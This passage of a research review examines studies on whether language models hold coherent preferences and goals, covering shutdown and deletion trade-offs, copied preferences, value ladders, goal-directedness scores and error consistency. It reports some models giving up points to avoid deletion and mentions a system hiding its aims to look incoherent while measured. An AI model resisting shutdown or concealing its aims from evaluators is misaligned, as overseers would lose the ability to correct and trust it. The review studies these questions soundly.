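The abstract reports 5 coherent combinations (10.4%) and 26 with no trade-off. The introduction gives the coherent share as 8.3%, which matches the four combinations with a sharp threshold and excludes the one with gradual change. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures.

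That seems too strong, mainly because the prompt gives the model the goal of maximising points. A model that picks 3 every time is following its instructions perfectly, and it is classified as "no trade-off". An agent with one overriding priority would behave the same way. The researchers observe that the Claude models were very reluctant to depart from 3.

The classification also penalizes noisy answers. A response counted as coherent only if the share of choices moved in one direction across all eleven levels. If a model's true chance of picking 3 were 95% at two neighbouring levels, 50 samples at each would show an apparent rise about 41% of the time and an apparent fall equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to losing capabilities ranged from 0 to 100%, but it counts as weak because the path was irregular.

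Some answers suggest that models reacted to alarming words without weighing the consequence. At level 0, the shutdown lasts no time at all, so choosing 3 carries no penalty. But the researchers' fitted curve for GPT-4o implies that it would still pick 3 only about 10% of the time. The wording of the question about losing capabilities is also a problem, because it describes the scale in terms of shutdown, from "no shutdown time" to "the longest shutdown imaginable". Gemini 2.5 Pro made the study's only gradual trade-off on this question.

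Some of the scenarios also have human templates. People fear death, and science fiction is full of machines that don't want to be switched off. Three of the five coherent cases involve deletion, where a model could most easily borrow from those stories. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points whenever there was any chance of deletion but ignored shutdowns of every length. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this as a specialised trigger, but a single ranking that puts permanent loss far below a temporary pause would produce the same choices.

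They also tested whether models might avoid penalties in order to earn more points later, by adding a line saying that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points less often, which is the opposite of what that explanation predicts. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but the estimated effect only shrank from −0.20 to −0.16. The final-round test used 10 samples per level instead of 50, which could account for the loss of significance.

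The experiment shows that large, regular trade-offs are rare under this particular prompt. It would be better evidence about goals if the prompt didn't state the model's goal. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that safety training may scatter the preferences, and suggest repeating the test on versions of the models that haven't had that training.

### Copying choices that reveal nothing

Another experiment shows that a model may need very little to adopt a preference. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They then told the models what people had chosen. In one version, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. They were choosing the larger sum each time, so these choices are no evidence of which currency they like.

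Next, the models gave their own preferences between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery with an even chance of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Both models were more willing to take the fixed sum when it came in the currency that people had chosen. The effect was substantial, at 0.72 standard deviations, and similar in size to the effect in a version where people gave up money to get their favourite currency, so the reports did carry information. GPT-4o wrongly inferred in every explanation that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

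The simulated participants copied less when copying cost them more money. In the version with informative reports, 37.5% of them took a fixed 10 when it was in the favoured currency but not when it was in the other one. Only 17% did so when the fixed sum was 5, half the lottery's average payout. Mikaelson and colleagues were looking for this kind of graded trade-off, and here it came from four reported choices by strangers. A model can therefore trade off a preference against money sensibly even when it has only just picked up that preference from its prompt.

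Yechiam and Tarabeih also described to Qwen an experiment in which people were either wary of losses or drawn to gambles. Qwen then weighted losses about 1.74 times as heavily as gains when the people were wary of losses, and about 0.94 times as heavily when they were drawn to gambles. The stated number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

The experiments put all of these human choices in the prompt, so they don't show that models copy preferences from their training data. Mazeika and colleagues didn't tell their models what anyone else had chosen. Still, the results make imitation more believable, because two capable models treated other people's behaviour as a reason to prefer something without taking into account what that behaviour meant.

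## Do coherent preferences carry over to stronger and weaker versions of the same option?

A list of scores can reproduce a model's past choices without predicting how it would choose among options that aren't on the list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, raise this objection to the study by Mazeika and colleagues. They cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who argues that representing choices with a utility function is easy and proves little. A Thurstonian model of 500 outcomes has a thousand adjustable numbers, enough to fit some chance patterns along with any real order.

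The usual safeguard is to hide some choices during fitting and then predict them. Mazeika and colleagues did this, and so did *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reports that fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of seven newer models' hidden choices. So the order isn't just an accident of fitting. But both outcomes in each hidden pair already had scores from other pairs, and it is harder to predict choices about an outcome that has no score yet. Suppose a model prefers ten minutes of happiness for one person to saving an alligator. If it does so because it values the happiness, it should also prefer ten minutes of greater happiness to saving the alligator.

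### One ranking or several

Hidden choices can also show whether one ranking is enough. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare every pair among 50 jokes, 50 potential victims of a runaway car, 50 US cities (by population) and 50 isotopes (by half-life). They then fitted a formula that allows for up to five rankings:

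$$P(i \succ j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

For each answer, the mixture model uses ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then picks between the two options at random, with equal odds, with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise chooses according to that ranking's scores $\theta$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Adding rankings nearly always improves the fit to the choices used to fit the model, so the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

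A model that needs several rankings for moral questions may have several sets of values or just be confused in several ways. Chawla and colleagues describe models as a "parliament of thoughts", which sounds like several sets of values, but half-lives have nothing to do with values. On the city questions, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in its main one, which the researchers call structured confusion. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for the cities, one for the car dilemmas and about three for the jokes.

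### How the value ladders work

Ajayi and colleagues tested new versions of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. They removed outcomes with no clear better or worse version, such as careers and films, and those that vary only in quantity, such as sums of money. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the property that made it worth choosing and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions. The researchers call the seven versions a value ladder, with the original outcome at step 4. One ladder describes ten minutes of happiness, from a faint flicker of contentment at step 1, through ordinary happiness at step 4, to happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before at step 7. For a bad outcome such as debt, the top step is the mildest version.

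OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders. To survive, a ladder had to meet three conditions:

- GPT-5.5 preferred the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons between steps.
- It did not find strong evidence that most of the steps changed something besides the chosen property.
- It could put the seven shuffled versions back in exactly the right order.

One hundred ladders survived. The researchers compared every step with the same 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, with the options in each order half the time. This gave 3,000 curves per model. Each curve consists of seven win rates $p_1,\dots,p_7$, the shares of trials in which the model picked each step over one fixed statement. A curve passes if a better version never wins less often than a worse one:

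$$p_1\le p_2\le\cdots\le p_7$$

In the researchers' illustration, a curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes. If step 5 wins 48% of the time instead of 65%, the curve fails because step 4 won 50%, even though the other five changes are all increases.

The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show a failure in GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open model that was asked to choose between steps on the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. The win rate of the happiness steps fell from step 3 to step 4 and again from step 6 to step 7. The model was therefore less willing to give up the alligator for a happy person than for a mildly happy one.

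### Which curves passed

When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of the curves passed. The table covers the six models that the researchers tested with reasoning off and on. A "clear rise" means that the model chose the ladder option more often as the steps improved, according to a statistical test.

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on | Clear rise, off | Clear rise, on |
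|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model is less coherent than Mini, with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, Nano, the smallest, is almost as coherent as the full model. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, two much smaller models that can't reason before answering, passed 60.0% and 58.2% of their curves, well above GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

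Ajayi and colleagues also checked whether the steps helped to predict hidden choices. For each ladder, they fitted

$$P(\text{model picks the ladder option})=\sigma\big(\alpha+\beta(t-4)+\gamma_c\big)$$

where $t$ is the step, $\beta$ is the effect of moving up one step, and $\gamma_c$ allows for some fixed statements being harder to beat than others. They fitted this to 80% of the combinations of step and statement and predicted the rest. If we take one hidden trial in which the model picked the ladder option and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the step numbers, this fell to 66%. The real steps predicted significantly better than shuffled ones for 95.1% of the ladders, pooled across models.

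Models respond to how good an option is, but not reliably at every step. Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested shutdowns and deletions. Intensity significantly affected choices in 23 of the 48 sets of responses, but only 5 counted as coherent.

The prediction test is still fairly easy. The formula had already been fitted to data from the same ladder and usually the same fixed statement, so its predictions mostly filled gaps in that data. A harder test would fit the formula to steps 1 to 5 and predict steps 6 and 7.

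### What reasoning adds

Nano passed more than twice as many curves with reasoning on as with it off. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so training can't have given it new values in between. Some of its incoherence without reasoning must therefore come from how it handled the question when choosing, which is a matter of competence.

But reasoning might also help a model apply values it already has, just as someone who writes out a budget may spend more in line with their aims. Ajayi and colleagues favour this view. They point out that reasoning helped least in the categories where models were least coherent, which suggests that it helps models use existing structure but doesn't create any. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. This evidence is weak because the religion category contains only one ladder,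 compared with four for life and species, so a single badly written ladder could explain the difference.

*BrainBench* (2026) reports that reasoning raised accuracy on commonsense questions, which involve no values, by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6, although it lowered accuracy on some kinds of question. GPT-5.4 gained much more on the ladders, 17 points, but a curve passes only if all six of its steps up avoid a dip. If each step does so with probability $q$, independently of the others, the curve passes with probability $q^6$. GPT-5.4's improvement then corresponds to $q$ rising from about 86% to 91%, and Opus 4.6's to a rise of less than one point. Reasoning may therefore help no more with preferences than with ordinary questions, though the two tests are too different for a firm comparison.

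Some of the extra passes may also come from flatter curves. A curve can pass even if the win rate stays the same from one step to the next, so a model that always picks the alligator passes with seven win rates of zero. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear rise. For Nano, flattening can't explain all of the extra passes. With reasoning, at most 23.2% of its curves lack a clear rise, so at least 35.0% both pass and clearly rise, compared with at most 25.3% without reasoning. For Mini and the full model, we can't tell from the published figures whether flattening explains all of the extra passes.

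Two details of the set-up make the size of the effect uncertain. When reasoning was on, the prompt also told the model to take its time. The researchers also list an output limit of only 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models with reasoning on, compared with 3,000 for Opus 4.6. They excluded replies they couldn't parse, so if the limit cut off some replies before the answer, the results would leave out the choices that needed the most thought.

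Reasoning can also change which option a model favours. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave models 285 dilemmas at different levels of thinking effort. Several models put a protected subject first less often at higher effort, but the pattern was not uniform. Reasoning might therefore make a model more coherent partly by changing how it ranks the options.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to contradict the idea that reasoning makes models more coherent. They found that the longer models reasoned, the less consistent their mistakes became, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Their measure is

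$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

where bias is the part of the error that repeats from one attempt to the next and variance is the part that changes. This is a share of the error, so it can rise while a model becomes steadier. If squared bias falls from 7 to 2 and variance falls from 3 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 30% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues also found that giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors somewhat more consistent. A model that happens to reason for a long time may be struggling with the question, whereas a researcher who turns reasoning on gives it more room on every question.

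### Why size might not help

The drop from Mini to the full GPT-5.4 doesn't fit the idea that a unified goal strengthens with scale, because a model with a single set of priorities should rate a better version at least as highly as a worse one. But the simplest competence explanation doesn't predict the drop either. Without reasoning, the full model is slightly better than Mini at ordering the steps directly (99.0% vs. 98.4%), so it doesn't seem to misunderstand which version is better.

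Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Six of their 16 model configurations come from the GPT-5.4 family, so the pattern could also be specific to how OpenAI trained those models.

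Difficulty may matter too. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU questions. The larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, and sometimes less so. Scale might likewise help much less with a hard choice, such as between an alligator's life and ten minutes of unusually strong happiness, than with an easy one, such as between an asteroid strike and a kayak.

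### How far to trust the strict rule

Small dips can appear by chance even when a model's underlying preferences are perfectly ordered. If its true win rates were those of the passing example, from 10% up to 90%, the observed curve would pass only about 40% of the time with 20 independent trials at each step. Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely a curve that only rises or only falls could match the observed win rates. On average, such a curve accounted for 93% of the variation, so the dips are usually small compared with the overall movement.

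Sampling noise can't explain all the failures, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time. Many of the dips probably come from the wording instead. In the happiness ladder, step 4 is Mazeika and colleagues' short original sentence, while steps 3 and 5 are longer descriptions written by Opus 4.6. The first dip in the alligator curve is at step 4, so GLM-4.5 may have been reacting to length or style. The low temperature also makes the test for a "clear rise" too generous, because the test counts 20 nearly identical answers as 20 pieces of evidence.

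A model can also misread intensity. Mikaelson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Geoff Keeling and others in which models sometimes treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely". The high accuracy on direct comparisons is evidence against misreading on this scale. But it is easier to tell that one version is better when the two are compared directly than when each is compared separately with an alligator.

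The checks by GPT-5.5 leave some doubt about the ladders. Human reviewers had 35 of them revised before the audit, but no panel of people ranked the final versions. In the check for unwanted changes, only 9 of the 146 ladders passed outright, and the researchers kept another 115 as inconclusive, so some steps may change more than the intended property. Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and also scored highest on them, perhaps because the test reflects its own judgments of what counts as a step up.

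The lowest score, for GLM-4.5 Base, needs particular caution. This model has had no training as an assistant, and 10.1% of its curves passed, compared with 79.5% for the Hybrid version. The slides present this as strong support for the view that a base model contains many possible characters and that later training selects among them. But the researchers scored the base model from its output probabilities instead of sampled answers. Ties between neighbouring steps count as passes, and the other models' win rates can easily tie, while precise probabilities hardly ever do. If the researchers used those probabilities directly in the curves, the test was much stricter for the base model.

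### Failing curves without cycles

Mazeika et al. and Wang et al. found that cycles become rarer as models become more capable. These findings are compatible with the ladder results, because a curve can fail without a cycle. Suppose a model picks step 5 over step 4 in 99% of trials, step 4 over the alligator in 90%, and step 5 over the alligator in 70%. Its majority choices rank step 5 first, step 4 second and the alligator last, so there is no cycle. But the curve fails because the win rate against the alligator drops from 90% at step 4 to 70% at step 5.

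For three options where $i$ usually beats $j$ and $j$ usually beats $k$, avoiding a cycle requires only $p_{ik}\ge 1/2$. The ladder rule in effect requires what Chawla and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity:

$$p_{ik}\ge\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})$$

They found significant violations of this condition in nearly every combination of model and subject, including the factual subjects. Ajayi and colleagues go too far when they describe a failing curve as a preference cycle, because it is one only if the better version loses to the fixed statement more often than it wins and the worse version wins more often than it loses.

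The difference also explains how a single ranking can predict 94.3% of GPT-5.4 Mini's hidden choices in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, although without reasoning the model passes only 54.1% of its ladder curves. A prediction counts as correct if it names the option the model usually picks, whatever the win rate. Buchanan and Foster found that models almost never chose a portfolio plainly worse than the alternative, but that adding a third, clearly inferior portfolio could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. They conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, and that this instability affects its choices only when two options are nearly equal.

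Position bias raises Wang and colleagues' cycle counts, which makes models look less consistent, but it makes them look more consistent on the ladders. If a model always answers "A", the option at every step wins half the time, so every curve passes. If weaker models have more position bias, cycle counts will overstate how much consistency improves with capability, and ladder scores will understate it. Ajayi and colleagues compared the steps with each other as well as with the fixed statements, so they could count the true cycles in their own data and see whether those become rarer in more capable models.

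## Can a model's pursuit of a goal be measured separately from its ability?

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be bad at measuring them, or it may be good at measuring them but stop too soon. Either could produce the same tower. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two cases in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They gave models a goal, tested the necessary abilities on their own, and estimated how fully each model used those abilities toward the goal, which they call goal-directedness.

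### Dividing by what the model could have done

Their formula compares three average results on the same task:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

$R_{\text{actual}}$ is what the model achieves, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what random actions achieve, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and a score of 0 means it did no better than random actions. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the model can do.

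The hard part is finding $R_{\text{full}}$. In the simplest task, the model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.9 cm and the average of nine readings by 0.3 cm.

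Everitt and colleagues also gave each model a smaller job, which was just to state the height of one block. They recorded its errors and used them in a simulation:

1. Take the true block heights from a real run of the tower task.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made in the smaller job.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest.
4. Record the true height of a tower made from that pair.

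The average over 10,000 simulated towers is $R_{\text{full}}$. Picking two blocks at random in the same simulation gives $R_{\text{random}}$.

With four blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. Suppose Model P and Model Q both build towers averaging 16 cm. Model P measures almost perfectly when measuring is its only task, so its simulated towers average 17 cm. Model Q makes large errors even then, so its simulated towers average 16 cm. Model P scores $(16-15)/(17-15)=0.5$, while Model Q scores $(16-15)/(16-15)=1$. The models perform equally well, but only Model Q performs as well as its measured ability allows.

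### How eight models scored

Everitt and colleagues ran the test in March and April 2025 on two models from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku), three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). They also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. Much stronger models have since replaced the eight they tested, so we can't infer from the scores how today's agents would do.

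There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model must do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose the two towers and build them, despite random disturbances and irrelevant text | The abilities for cognitive effort, plus building a requested arrangement |
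| Combined | Measure the blocks, then choose and build the two towers | All of the above |

Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the information-gathering and combined tasks were small enough to be uncertain. Models usually fell short because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor tower without taking any more.

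The scores also separated ability from its use, as the formula was designed to do. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement when told which one to build, but they did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task, so their goal-directedness was lower. No model did that task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as expected from their separate abilities, so they scored very high on goal-directedness.

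Models often perform worse as a conversation grows longer, which could also explain the shortfall. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once, though Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes didn't. Conversation length therefore doesn't explain most of the gap, at least for the Gemini models.

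The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on two other signs of persistence, which were how much a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down and the median number of readings it took when estimating heights. The exceptions were the Gemini models on the falling tower and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the readings. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is a property of a model that is somewhat independent of the task.

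That conclusion needs a wider range of tasks. All four tasks use blocks and most share subtasks, so a mistake in estimating one ability would affect several scores in the same direction. The pattern for readings is also much weaker with the mean than with the median, which the researchers preferred because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement. They say firmly establishing the property would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

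Encouragement also affected how well Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the towers fell far short of what its measured ability allowed. This suggests that a model's goal-directedness depends on more than the tone of the prompt, though one model's result on one task is weak evidence.

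### What a low or high score can mean

The calculation assumes that a model understands how the small jobs fit together. If it doesn't, a low score reflects poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the tasks every model needed prompting to look beyond the first arrangement it thought of.

A more serious difficulty is that the small jobs also require effort. Suppose a model takes only one reading of each block in every task. Its height estimates will be equally poor in the small job and the large one, so $R_{\text{full}}$ will equal $R_{\text{actual}}$ and the model will score 1. In the example above, Model Q might measure well if it took more readings, but its score would not show this. In one of the published height-estimation runs, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three readings, although there was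 no limit on the number it could take.

So the score measures how much a model's effort drops between a small job and a larger one. Everitt and colleagues assume that small jobs need less goal-directedness, which seems reasonable, and they found such drops in most models. But a score of 1 is weaker evidence than a low score, because a model that makes too little effort on both jobs can also score 1.

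A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers may train models to keep replies short and finish promptly, and such a model might trade some accuracy for speed. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who weigh any explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy.

### Measures that mix in ability

Older measures don't make this adjustment. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, using the same kind of noise model as the S-shaped curve for forced choices. The average logarithm of the probability given to the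 mouse's actual move is then

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$$

A coin-flip prediction gives $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

The older measure doesn't depend on why a mouse misses the cheese. Suppose two mice each pick the right side 80% of the time. One has a weak nose and can't do better, while the other has a perfect nose and could be right every time. Both score 0.19 under the older measure. Under Everitt and colleagues' formula, the first mouse scores $(80-50)/(80-50)=1$ and the second scores $(80-50)/(100-50)=0.6$.

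Everitt and colleagues criticise this approach for equating goal-directedness with task performance. Their main objection is right, since a less able system with the same goal will usually get a lower score. But the approach doesn't quite equate the two. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable once we know where the cheese is.

The older measure is still useful for studying unified goals, because researchers can use it to search a set of candidate utility functions when they don't know what a system is aiming at. They would have to restrict the set because, as Shah points out, some utility function fits almost any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. In the quiz about city populations, a model's answers don't change how many people live in Lagos, so it would score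 zero for the goal of increasing Lagos's population, however orderly its answers were. The same applies to hypothetical forced choices if the supposed goal concerns real asteroids and real kayaks, since the model's reply causes neither outcome.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a system's behaviour looks as if something optimised it. One version of their score is

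$$G=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{near-optimal for a random reward})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{random})}$$

One way to estimate goal-directedness is to train a classifier on equal numbers of optimised and random examples. If the classifier is 80% confident that some behaviour is optimised, the score is $0.8/0.2=4$. In toy worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the system tended to stay where it was, which optimised systems did less. But a bad planner will look more random than a good one seeking the same reward, so this score also mixes ability with goal-directedness.

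Xu and Rivera then tried a related idea on Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on feedback about one randomly chosen token in each text and others on feedback about every token. A classifier could tell the copies apart from their activations, and it still worked on a second set of maths problems. So the two kinds of training affect activations differently, but it's less clear that the copies trained on sparse feedback pursue goals any more than the others do.

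Another way to control for ability is to compare similarly capable systems. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a mathematical model for measuring propensities (systematic tendencies) alongside abilities. One example question offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, but a model that can do this arithmetic might still take the certain $10 because it avoids risk. The study found that differences in propensities led to predictable differences in performance among systems with similar abilities. It measured four propensities, including risk aversion and a preference for red or blue. A model could have strong, stable tendencies on all four without any goal connecting them.

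### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele and colleagues measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies between attempts. They use it to distinguish a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, which they expect to fail in the same way each time, from a "hot mess", which fails differently from one attempt to the next. They found that models' mistakes become less consistent as the models reason for longer.

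Their coding test shows how the measure works. They ran each model 30 times on the 500 problems in a version of SWE-bench and recorded which automatic checks its code passed. If a model passes a check in a fraction $p$ of its runs, its error on that check is $1-p$, which splits into two parts:

$$1-p=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose one model always passes the first of two checks and always fails the second, while another passes each check half the time. Both pass half the checks overall, but error-incoherence is 0% for the model that always fails the same check and 50% for the one whose failures vary.

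For a single check, dividing the variance by the total error gives $p$, so error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A check that a model fails once in 30 runs counts as about 97% incoherent, and one it never passes counts as 0%. Occasional slips therefore look like incoherence, while tasks the model can't do look like consistent pursuit of the wrong outcome.

Besides coding, Hägele and colleagues used MMLU, the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, questions about safety-related attitudes such as willingness to be shut down, and a small optimisation problem. In the summer of 2025, they tested mainly Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family.

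The link between longer attempts and less consistent errors also appeared in coding, where length was measured by the number of actions a model took instead of the length of its reasoning. For each problem, the runs were split at the median number of actions. The longer runs scored about as well as the shorter ones, but their errors varied much more. Problem difficulty alone can't explain this, because both groups faced the same problems.

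On multiple-choice questions, answers may vary more across longer attempts partly because of the questions themselves. A short argument might plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. Almost any reasoner would then vary more on longer attempts, so the variation wouldn't be much evidence about whether the model has a stable goal.

The results for model size are less clear. The researchers also tested the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size in Gemma but not in Llama. The blogger RobertM points out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that Gemma's error-incoherence fell with size on the other four groups of questions. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the result for longer tasks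 as their most robust. The size results don't show models steadily converging on stable goals or steadily becoming messier as they grow.

The study also shows that errors can become more consistent without any change in the model or its goals. The researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias and variance both start at 0.2, error-incoherence is 50%. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence to 20%.

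### A wrong goal or a stable misunderstanding?

If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, its error is consistent, but a false belief explains it without any need for a goal. So even if bias accounts for a high share of a model's error, that alone doesn't show that the model is pursuing a goal other than the assigned task.

Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The algorithm and the target were the same for every network. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

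RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it isn't evidence about misaligned goals. He seems to be right, because Hägele and colleagues themselves report that the smaller networks eventually could no longer follow the correct path and stalled. A network that keeps stalling in the wrong place has a large repeated error, but nothing suggests that it had that place as a goal.

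He also objects that error-incoherence is only a share of a model's error, so a model that almost never fails could score high on it. A rock, he adds, is completely coherent by this definition because it does the same thing every time. In a reply to the post, the researchers agreed with some of the criticisms. They suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measure, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

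A commenter on the post argues that the measure is relevant because a very capable system with the wrong goal should be able to achieve it, and so should fail in the same direction each time. Varied failures would then be some evidence that a system does not fit this description. This is a fair argument about ordinary mistakes, but a goal can also produce varied behaviour. Another commenter notes that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, and RobertM argues that a system hiding its aims could look both friendly and incoherent while researchers were measuring it.

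Knowing what a model believes helps distinguish a wrong goal from a misunderstanding. Everitt and colleagues' separate tests could provide some of this information. If a model states a fact correctly when asked about it alone but repeatedly gets it wrong in a larger task, ignorance is a less likely explanation.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square, and looked for beliefs in its activations. The model made more wrong moves on grids that were larger or had more walls, as we would expect if ability limited it. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference. The researchers warn that ability can distort any measure based only on behaviour.

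Probes trained on the model's activations recovered coarse maps of where the model placed itself and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with these maps, so a move that is wrong on the real grid can be sensible on its internal map. Then the error comes from a false belief about the grid, and the model may still be heading for the right goal.

Some of the wrong moves are harder to explain. Arghal and colleagues added a useless key to grids that had no door. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It may have wrongly judged that it needed the key, or keys may trigger a separate disposition to collect them, as they would in a system with contextual values. A probe that finds only the model's position and the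 goal can't distinguish these explanations.

### Goals that come from the task

Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and they say that this leaves out any goals of its own. A model that put its full ability into whatever it was told to do would score 1 on every task, even when the goals were opposites, such as building towers and knocking them down. A model that cared most about finishing quickly might score badly on both tasks, even though a single priority guided everything it did.

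The agreement that Everitt and colleagues found across tasks is therefore compatible with a unified goal but isn't evidence for one. It suggests that some models use more of their ability on assigned work than others. Even if larger models scored higher, we wouldn't know whether they had acquired any lasting aims.

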